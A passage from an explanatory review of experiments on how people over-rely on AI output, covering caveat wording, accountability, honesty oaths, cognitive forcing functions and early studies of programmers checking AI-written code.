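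First-person wording may work better because people are more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the system's own limitations. When asked why the system sounded uncertain, 21% of the people who saw first-person wording mentioned those limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal wording. The disclaimer on the LSAT questions also used the first person, whereas ChatGPT's warning refers to the product by name. That might help explain why only the disclaimer had an effect, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

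The wording also affects how much people rely on a model. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people could use a model's answer or look the question up themselves. They relied on the model 4% of the time when its answer began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

Links to sources may help more than either kind of caveat, because they give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when these came with sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

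### How often a model should add caveats

Companies that train models can influence how often these phrases appear. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and it plays a crucial role in Claude's training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. A policy on caveats in such a document would affect all of a model's users at once, but checking whether it works requires examining the model's answers.

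One argument for frequent caveats is that models can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which leaves readers with few other signs of an error. Even the randomly placed caveats in the medical experiment led people to accept fewer errors. The people who saw first-person caveats also did no worse overall on the questions the AI answered correctly. Some unnecessary checking is reasonable if an accepted error could lead to a security hole or the wrong treatment.

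The main argument for using caveats sparingly is that readers may stop noticing them, since a caveat on every answer is effectively a standing notice. Readers may also see the caveats as legal caution. One participant thought the system sounded uncertain "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Frequent caveats can also make people less willing to use a useful tool. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system was 2.91 among people who saw first-person caveats and 3.25 among those who saw none.

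How much caveats help depends largely on whether the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a coding assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the developer has time to check 20. If the assistant adds caveats to 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, checking those 20 gives her a chance to catch 8 errors. If it places the 20 caveats at random, they will cover only about 2 errors. If it adds a caveat to all 100, she has to choose which 20 to check, and without other clues her choices will also include about 2 errors.

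Kim and colleagues noted in 2024 that how uncertain models sounded was a poor guide to their accuracy, though this may have improved since. Matching the two seems to help. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and others in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Selective caveats are therefore better if a model can recognise its likely mistakes. If it can't, frequent caveats may still prevent some errors, at least until people stop reading them.

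### Short sessions and little record of checking

All of these results come from short sessions. The median participant in the LSAT and jar experiment finished in under ten minutes, the misinformation experiments took about as long, and the medical questions took about 20 minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would stay effective over long-term use, and suggest that it may suit new or occasional users best.

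Mistakes also had almost no consequences. People in the LSAT and jar experiment were paid $1.28 for taking part and earned an average bonus of 7 cents for correct answers. They had little reason to act on a notice, which could make it look less effective than it is. But people who know they are in an experiment may also guess its purpose and become more careful, which could make the notice look more effective than it is.

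The AI was also wrong far more often than a useful assistant would be. In the medical experiment, half of the answers were wrong, and a first-person caveat stopped people from accepting nearly three wrong answers for each right answer it led them to reject. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people reacted the same way, the caveat would lead them to reject about seven right answers for each error it prevented.

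In the LSAT and diagnosis experiments, people also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Bo and colleagues point out that this could itself make people think harder. Developers, by contrast, usually ask an agent for a function without first writing their own version.

Few of the experiments recorded whether participants checked the AI's answers. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies in their review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

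People's own accounts are a poor substitute. In the medical experiment, participants opened at least one of the AI's links on about a third of the questions, but reported basing their answer on the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have read only the titles. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

If an experiment doesn't record whether people checked the AI's work, it is hard to tell why a notice had no effect. People may have ignored the notice, in which case a more noticeable one could help. Or they may have checked and missed the error, which would mean they needed an easier way to check.

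## Experiments that made people answerable for the result

Participants in the notice experiments could ignore the warning without explaining themselves to anyone. When people are held accountable, someone else may ask how they reached their decision. Psychologists studied the effects of accountability long before AI coding tools existed and found that it often doesn't help.

### When accountability improves thinking

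Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can improve people's judgement, worsen it or have no effect. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know and who cares more about how they reached the decision than about which option they chose. This combination is uncommon in ordinary work. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

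The audience and timing of accountability matter because they determine the easiest way to avoid criticism. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, who they were told was liberal or conservative, or about whose views they were told nothing. Some people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others did so afterwards.

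People who knew the listener's politics moved their stated opinions towards the listener's. People who didn't know and wrote down their thoughts first considered more sides of the issue and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position used their thoughts mainly to defend it.

If a developer's manager is openly enthusiastic about AI-written code, she can avoid criticism by approving it. If she expects questions from a colleague whose opinion she can't guess, she has a reason to look for weaknesses herself. But most sign-offs come after she has accepted the code and built on it, and if the questions come then, she may spend her effort defending it.

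*Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

*Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) describes four things that make people feel accountable: somebody is watching, their name will be on the result, they will have to give reasons, or an assessment of their work will have consequences. A typical responsibility reminder covers only the second of these. A pull request can add the third if the reviewer asks for reasons.

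Companies can hold a developer accountable for the outcome (whether the code failed) or for the process (how she checked it). According to Gill and colleagues, outcome accountability has shown few benefits in behavioural research, partly because the stress it causes can interfere with demanding thought. Evidence from schools is more favourable. Most field studies of high-stakes testing found gains in at least some schools, grades or subjects, though schools also narrowed their teaching to what the tests covered.

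Holding people accountable for outcomes is especially hard when defects are silent. The password-reset bug might go unnoticed for a year, and by then the developer may have changed jobs. A colleague who checked nothing may also have had no bugs through luck. A company can instead ask about the process the same day the work is done.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, sets out the cases for outcome and process accountability in intelligence agencies. People can manipulate outcome measures. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, the managers changed when they shipped goods and prepaid for services to produce steady growth. A software team that answered for its bug count could similarly start classifying bugs as feature requests. Process accountability can turn into a ritual for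 deflecting awkward questions. Reviewers might learn which phrases satisfy the auditor and paste them into every approval.

Process accountability may also suit only some tasks. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen note that it leads people to use more information, and suggest that it may help only when the task requires them to weigh all of that information. Tetlock and Mellers mention experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to details of little relevance. A reviewer who expects questions might therefore write 12 comments on naming and formatting and miss that the code confuses seconds with milliseconds.

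Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability, like a general warning, can change a person's threshold without improving discrimination. In their example, an analyst must judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. If the analyst expects blame only for missing a programme, false alarms are the safer choice. Similarly, a company that investigates every bug but never asks about discarded code gives its reviewers a reason to reject too much.

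### Simulated flights

The classic experiments on accountability and automation used simulated flying. Skitka describes the basic task in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map, and recommended which button to press.

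The study in the report shows how strong automation bias can be, although it did not vary accountability. Eighty students took part, and half of them had the aid. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 among students without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. The aid was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

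All of the students with the aid had been told beforehand that it could be wrong and that the other instruments, which they could check, were always accurate. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, so the warning didn't prevent most of these errors. The study can't show whether it prevented some, because there was no group without the warning.

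Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability would help with a similar task. They made some students answerable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias, measured by omission and commission errors. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses of attention, and commission errors to students failing to consider other information and believing that the aid's judgement was better than their own.

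These results are more encouraging than those for general notices, and they extend to omission errors, which a reminder to check the output would probably not prevent. A student who is accountable for the whole flight has a reason to watch the gauges even when the aid gives no alert.

What the students were accountable for probably mattered a great deal. A student accountable only for keeping the marker on the target would have had good reason to leave the gauges to the aid. Similarly, if a developer has to explain every late feature but is never asked about her checking, accountability could make her accept more AI code. She has to weigh a reminder that she is "responsible for the code" against whatever her manager asks about each week.

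In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to professional pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Assigning accountability to the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. But those who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

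The second finding is only a correlation, from an analysis done after the experiment. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without either causing the other. The first finding suggests that results from students may not apply to professionals. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to the accountability they feel. The same could be true of experienced engineers who have had their names on production code for years.

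A smaller experiment also found that accountability helped students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountability may therefore matter most when the tool is unreliable, which would make it less useful for today's coding assistants. However, the experiment compared only two levels of reliability, so it is weak evidence for this pattern.

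Higher stakes can have a similar effect even when people don't have to explain their decisions. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people under more performance pressure used AI advice more appropriately and rejected more of the wrong advice, whether or not the AI explained itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that a higher bonus for solving mazes reduced overreliance. Some of the benefit of accountability may therefore come from giving people more to lose.

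### Radiologists and the patient's file

Bernstein, Atalay and Dibble (2023), in *Can incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested a different kind of pressure, created by keeping a record of the AI's opinion. Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis for having partly guessed the experiment's purpose.

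The first session had no AI. In the other three, an invented AI system labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and the researchers made it wrong on the same 12 X-rays each time. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's result would be deleted and would not be kept in the patient's file in clinical use. In another, they said that it would be kept. In the last session the result was also kept, and the system drew a box around any area it called suspicious. These are the error rates on the 12 X-rays:

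| | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 X-rays) | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| **AI result deleted** | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| **AI result kept** | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| **AI result kept, with box** | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led to many more errors in every session, though the comparison with the first session somewhat exaggerates the harm. The researchers assigned the AI's mistakes to X-rays that the radiologists had tended to read correctly without it, and some of those correct readings may have been lucky.

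Radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI's result was kept than when it was deleted (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Keeping the result made no clear difference when the AI was right, so there was no visible benefit to offset the extra errors.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its opinion is on file. If a radiologist overrules the AI and a tumour appears later, the file will show that the AI had flagged it. This resembles the conformity in the experiment on political opinions, because the radiologist can guess what a future critic will point to.

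The effect of keeping the AI's result on record is small and uncertain. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. The radiologists had no real patients and faced no lawsuits, so the effect may have been weaker than it would be in a hospital. In the "kept" sessions, they were also told that their own answers would be stored, so the experiment can't separate the effect of storing the AI's result from the effect of storing theirs.

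The box seemed to help more. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), even though the AI drew no box on X-rays it called normal. The researchers think boxes on other X-rays saved effort, which left more attention for those without boxes. But the session with the box always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

OWASP recommends that software companies record who approved an AI-generated change. If the record also includes an AI reviewer's verdict of "no problems found", a human reviewer risks looking foolish by objecting and can cite the verdict as an excuse for approving a faulty change. Recording the human's reasons before showing them the AI's verdict might avoid this, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test it.

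### Programmers who have to answer to each other

Accountability in programming can also take a milder form, in which a partner can see how someone uses the AI. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) studied 20 computer science students in ten pairs. Each student worked alone with an AI assistant, with a partner while each had their own assistant, and with a partner while sharing one. The assistant could offer unprompted hints but was designed not to reveal solutions too early.

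Students relied significantly less on AI-generated code when they had a partner, and the effect was strongest when they shared the assistant. They also felt more responsible for understanding its suggestions before using them. Some said they used the AI more responsibly because they knew their partner was watching.

A partner can also contribute ideas and code, which leaves less for the AI to do. That can't fully explain why sharing one assistant had a stronger effect than having two assistants, since students had a partner in both cases. But two people who share an assistant may also have fewer chances to use it, so being watched is not the only possible reason for the stronger effect.

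The experiment's main results concern learning, the feeling of working with someone, and reliance on AI code. None of these measures how many AI errors the students accepted. A student who uses 30 lines of AI code instead of 60 may have left out faulty lines, or she may have replaced correct lines with her own bugs.

Accountability between colleagues could weaken if an AI takes over the reviewer's job. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers cited personal standards, professional integrity, reputation and pride in their code. The researchers then ran four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent an hour reviewing code together and another hour on reviews by a language model.

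In the human reviews, responsibility for the code passed from its author to the whole group. The AI reviews disrupted this process. Engineers doubted the model's reliability, and, as Alami and colleagues put it, "one cannot be accountable to an LLM." When a model reviews code, the author doesn't risk her reputation with a colleague, and no colleague is embarrassed for approving a bug.

This finding comes from a small number of simulated sessions, and the AI reviews always followed the human ones. It also describes how engineers felt about accountability, which may not match how many bugs they let through. An AI reviewer could find enough extra bugs to compensate for a weaker sense of shared responsibility. But a team that replaces the human reviewer with a model loses the person who would have asked the author to explain the code, even if it keeps the rule that "the author is responsible".

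Nehme, Memarian Esfahani and colleagues (2025), in *Security-Compliance and Accountability*, propose a more direct test, a controlled experiment with four groups. The groups would differ in whether an AI coding assistant displays a label describing the code as meeting a security standard, such as "OWASP-compliant", and whether it displays a cue that the developer is accountable.

The researchers expect developers to treat the label as an endorsement and do fewer security checks. They expect the accountability cue to offset part of this effect by making developers examine the code more carefully. Comparing all four groups would show whether the cue helps in general or mainly when a reassuring label has made people careless.

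The paper gives a design and predictions but no results. Such an experiment would be particularly useful if it included both secure and flawed code, and recorded what developers checked as well as what they accepted.

A related trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is under way at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, and its entry in a public trial registry lists an end date of December 2027. Participants predict demand for a product, with or without an AI tool, and the researchers vary how much participants trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors. A demand forecast is a single number, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about how people read a long diff.

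### Signed statements and honesty oaths

Signing for work makes a person personally responsible for it without requiring a conversation. The best large-scale evidence on signed or typed promises concerns honesty. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, who played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. The effect depended on the wording. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no statistically clear effect.

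Players in the tax game knew their true income and only had to decide whether to report it, whereas a code reviewer usually doesn't know whether the code contains a bug. She can honestly sign "I have reviewed this change" and still have missed a bug, because promising to be honest doesn't make her more observant.

An oath could still discourage people from claiming reviews they never did. Suppose a company approves 1,000 AI-written changes, 100 of them flawed, and reviewers sign for 200 of the 1,000 without reading them. If an oath halved that number, reviewers would read 100 more changes, about 10 of them flawed. If they found half of those flaws, the oath would prevent about five accepted errors. The benefit would be larger where more people sign without reading, and close to zero where everyone already reads the code.

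The wording could also cover something the reviewer knows for certain, such as "I requested a reset link, waited 31 minutes and confirmed that it no longer worked." She would be lying if she signed that without running the test, whereas she could easily sign "I take responsibility for this change" without having done anything. She would need to see the statement before she started the review, while she still had time to run the test.

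## Experiments that required thought before acceptance

People can sign a statement or read a reminder without thinking about the work. A cognitive forcing function is a step in the interface that makes users think before they can accept AI output. For example, an editor could hide the password-reset function the AI wrote until the developer has written down what should happen to a reset link after 31 minutes.

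### From medical checklists to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes settle on a diagnosis too early and stop considering alternatives. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, proposed prompts that interrupt automatic reasoning at a point chosen in advance. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* applies this to a patient whose asthma treatment isn't working. The doctor takes a "diagnostic time-out" to ask whether the patient has asthma at all, rather than which drug to add. The TWED checklist, described in *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, has the same purpose. It prompts doctors to ask what else could be wrong and whether they have enough evidence for their first diagnosis.

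Training clinicians to avoid cognitive errors has had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who learned about these errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, but training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Trained people still have to remember to use the strategy, whereas software can require it every time.

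Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether requiring people to think before accepting an AI's suggestions would reduce overreliance on it. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

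The researchers designed three forcing functions. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's level of confidence, or had no AI. These are the results for the choice of which ingredient to remove:

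| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Chose correctly when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Chose correctly across all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance (p = 0.003), but on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people without AI. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

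Overall accuracy hardly changed either. In 100 questions, the forcing functions would add about five correct answers among the 25 with a wrong suggestion. Since the total rose by only about one, people must have lost about four correct answers among the other 75. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the forcing functions reduced reliance on correct suggestions. By a rough calculation from the rounded averages, discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people may have become slightly more discerning as well as more suspicious.

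Buçinca and colleagues offer limited evidence for their conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People rated the forcing functions as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. The three forcing functions also did not differ significantly from each other in effectiveness or ratings. The conclusion depends mostly on correlations, such as the finding that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. That correlation could also have arisen because people who noticed the AI's mistakes came to trust it less.

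The researchers also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them in half by score. Forcing functions reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the high-scoring half and from 50% to 37% in the low-scoring half. Only the first reduction was significant, and only the high scorers got significantly more whole decisions right when the AI was wrong. But both halves became much better at choosing the ingredient to remove, and a significant result in only one half doesn't prove that the halves differ. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing functions less than the immediate suggestions, while low scorers showed no such difference.

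*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment (n = 373) on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The failure was most marked among participants with a low need for cognition.

### Students who had to justify each decision

Waiting 30 seconds gives people time to think but doesn't require them to. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a more demanding step, writing a reason for each decision.

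The researchers ran the experiment during a data science class at a US university. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal, four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth proposed an unsuitable structure. The researchers checked a random sample of 152 suggestions and found that 147 matched their design.

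The main comparison included 129 students. They all had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 64 of them also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision only** | 65% | 81% | 0.5 |
| **Decision and written reason** | 41% | 86% | 1.3 |

The d′ values are calculated from the overall acceptance rates. Without written reasons, students rejected 35% of flawed suggestions and 19% of sound ones, so d′ is −0.39 − (−0.88), or about 0.5. With reasons, they rejected 59% and 14%, so d′ is 0.23 − (−1.08), or about 1.3. Writing reasons therefore seems to have helped students tell flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just made them more willing to reject suggestions. With reasons, students accepted on average about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions. Acceptance fell significantly for every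 type of flaw, and the small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance.

All of the students also saw the note "AI generated content can include mistakes" below the suggestions. The 65% acceptance rate therefore occurred with the note in place, and the improvement was in addition to any effect the note had. The experiment can't show whether the note prevented any errors, because every group saw it.

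Another 62 students first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, as in many commercial writing tools. About 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, which indicates that extra clicks alone did little to reduce this. Only 16% of the students who had to write reasons accepted everything, although the difference from the decision-only group was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

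Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. This probably mattered, because accepting did not let them avoid the extra work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people were more reluctant to reject anything when only rejection took extra work.

The experiment can't show why the written reasons helped. Students who wrote them also took longer, and the request for a reason may have hinted that something was wrong with the suggestions. Tao and colleagues argue that such a hint would have made students more suspicious of everything, which didn't happen. They propose testing whether the extra time explains the result by having another group write just as much without evaluating the suggestions.

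### Weak reasons and missed flaws

Many students satisfied the requirement without much analysis. They most often justified accepting flawed suggestions with vague praise, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable." One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice." Others repeated the benefits stated in the AI's suggestions, such as better flow, without checking whether the change suited their proposal. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion for the same reason, "Not really necessary."

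Students also rejected flawed suggestions for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Among those who rejected the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true. A few looked for the source, and one noted that even the journal's name sounded made up. Others relied on what they already knew about learning theories or said the claim needed further checking.

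A rejection for the wrong reason counts as a success in the results, but it may not protect the student next time. A student who rejects an invented theory because it contradicts her argument might accept an invented theory that supports it. A developer might reject an invented software package because she prefers few packages, then accept another invented one that seems essential.

Tao and colleagues suspect that asking for written reasons mostly helps people who already know enough to spot the flaw. They couldn't test this because the students were anonymous and took no knowledge test beforehand. They suggest adding specific questions about what to check and what evidence to look for. For code, "Which units does each time value use?" would probably be more useful than "Why are you accepting this?"

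### Questions about an AI's plan

More specific questions don't always help either. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Each task came with the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. The researchers put errors in three of the plans, and these carried over into the drafts. One plan had a wrong step, one was missing a step and one had irrelevant steps.

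Before giving their final assessment, some participants had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Others had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer flawed outputs than people who answered the "what if" question (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than no question.

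A second analysis in the paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, estimated accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group, but in the main analysis the assumptions group was the most accurate. The adjusted analysis may have accidentally predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, since reversing its figures would put all four groups in the same order as in the main analysis. But Ghosh and colleagues don't mention such a mistake and describe the two analyses as consistent. Either way, the adjusted difference between the assumptions group and the control group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33).

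People's opinions were also a poor guide to what worked. They rated the combination of both questions as significantly more helpful than either question alone, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions prompted some to return to the source material or inspect steps they had skipped. But people could answer both questions without finding the error, because the researchers didn't treat any answer as right or wrong. Tao's students, by contrast, had to take a position on the flawed suggestion itself.

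### When people already catch most errors

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its policies, such as those on holidays and health insurance. Each question came with a company document and an AI-written answer, which employees could keep, edit or replace. Half of the AI's answers were hallucinations, meaning the document didn't support them.

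The researchers assigned each employee one of three forcing functions and applied it to only some of the tasks. One required employees to write their own answer before seeing the AI's. Another required them to read the document before seeing the rest of the task. The third highlighted passages in the document that resembled the AI's answer, so it was closer to an aid for checking than a requirement to think.

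Forcing functions did not significantly improve the quality of the final answers (p = 0.079) or make the hallucinations less harmful. But employees used text from the hallucinated answers in only 13% of cases, compared with 92% for the correct answers. These rates give a d′ of about 2.5, much higher than in the experiment with students. Employees used hallucinated text about 18 times, so there was very little overreliance to reduce and too few cases to compare three designs reliably.

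The employees may have done well because checking was easy. The documents averaged 555 words and were on the screen, and the instructions told everyone to check the AI's answer against them. This would fit the maze experiments, where easier checking also helped.

Writing an answer first did not always protect people from the AI's mistakes. Some employees added the AI's wrong information to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. In a final answer about booking a hotel for a private trip, one employee told the customer to use the company credit card and then to pay with a personal one. People in the meal experiment had to choose one ingredient, but a written answer can include both right and wrong information. A developer could similarly keep her own 30-minute check and add the AI's faulty one.

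The extra work may also have made people rely on the AI more later. When the forcing functions were switched off, employees who had sometimes been required to first write their own answer used AI text in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% for the highlighting group, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.09). Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were compensating for the earlier effort, and recommend forcing functions only when the AI isn't highly confident.

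### Empty reasons and risky changes

Written reasons, like process accountability, can become a formality. For some of Tao's students, this happened within a single session. The ten who wrote reasons but still accepted everything took a median of about two minutes for all eight suggestions, compared with about five minutes for the rest of their group. A developer who sees the same box 20 times a day has more chances to form this habit, and she could have the AI write the reasons.

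One way to discourage empty reasons is to have someone else read them. Tao and colleagues suggest including students' reasons in their assessment, which would add accountability to the forcing function. Software could also check whether the user has thought about the task. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) proposes making AI help available only after the user has engaged with the task, and compares this with a similar wait that ends regardless of what the user does. That comparison could separate the benefit of engagement from that of delay.

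Another reply is to require reasons only when a mistake would be serious. Excluding those who accepted everything, Tao's students took a median of about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without them, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. If only 5 in 100 suggestions were flawed and written reasons reduced acceptance of flawed ones by the same 24 percentage points, checking 100 suggestions would take about 37 minutes longer and prevent 1.2 accepted errors, or roughly one for every extra half-hour. That would be time well spent to prevent a security hole, but not a clumsy variable name. Preventing each error could take even longer, because people tend to miss more flaws when flaws are rare.

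A software team could therefore require a written reason for changes to logins, payments or the deletion of data, and handle other changes as usual. Developers would see this request less often, so they might also get used to it more slowly. Buçinca and colleagues recommend saving the most effective forcing functions for the few decisions where they are likely to improve the result substantially.

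It is hard to know in advance which changes are risky. A rule based on file names would cover the password-reset function but could miss the same unit mix-up in a general-purpose timer that the login code uses. None of these four experiments tested asking for reasons selectively, so its advantages over asking every time are still a prediction.

### Evidence from longer use

The experiments with AI were all short. Buçinca's participants took about 15 minutes, Ashktorab's about 30 and Ghosh's about an hour, while Tao's students took part in a single ungraded class activity. They don't show whether forcing functions still reduce how many AI errors people accept after weeks of use.

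Some teachers already have students write down their reasons over longer periods. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require students to keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words on each piece of AI output they accept or reject. They also describe a study by Alshehri and others, in which students kept similar logs during a writing course. The students' writing became more fluent, and they reported thinking more critically. But the logs were only one part of the course, and the researchers did not measure whether students accepted fewer flawed suggestions.

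The best long-term evidence on typed reasons comes from doctors prescribing antibiotics without AI. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert that appeared when a doctor prescribed antibiotics for certain respiratory infections. It summarised the guidelines and prompted the doctor to type a reason, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record. If the doctor gave no reason, the record would state, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." Doctors who cancelled the prescription did not have to explain why.

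A small pilot trial found no significant effect. In the larger 18-month trial, inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among doctors who had to give reasons and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, according to MDedge's *behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports a reduction of 7 percentage points relative to the control group.

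The trial suggests that requiring doctors to write reasons can keep working for more than a year, but it doesn't separate the effect of writing a reason from that of knowing that colleagues might read it. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials on prescribing for children, found that measures involving accountability and feedback had more consistent effects than digital tools alone. The doctors in the trial also had guidelines on when antibiotics were inappropriate, whereas a developer looking for a silent defect has no comparable rule.

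The effect weakened when the requirement ended, so much of the benefit apparently depended on doctors still having to give reasons. Over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among the doctors who had given reasons, while it fell from about 14% to 12% in the control clinics, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*.

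## Experiments with programmers checking AI-written code

Most of the experiments described so far used puzzles, exam questions, medical cases or short texts. Researchers have tested programmers less often. In a well-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks that each involved a security risk. Thirty-three of them could request code from codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that now looks primitive. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web.

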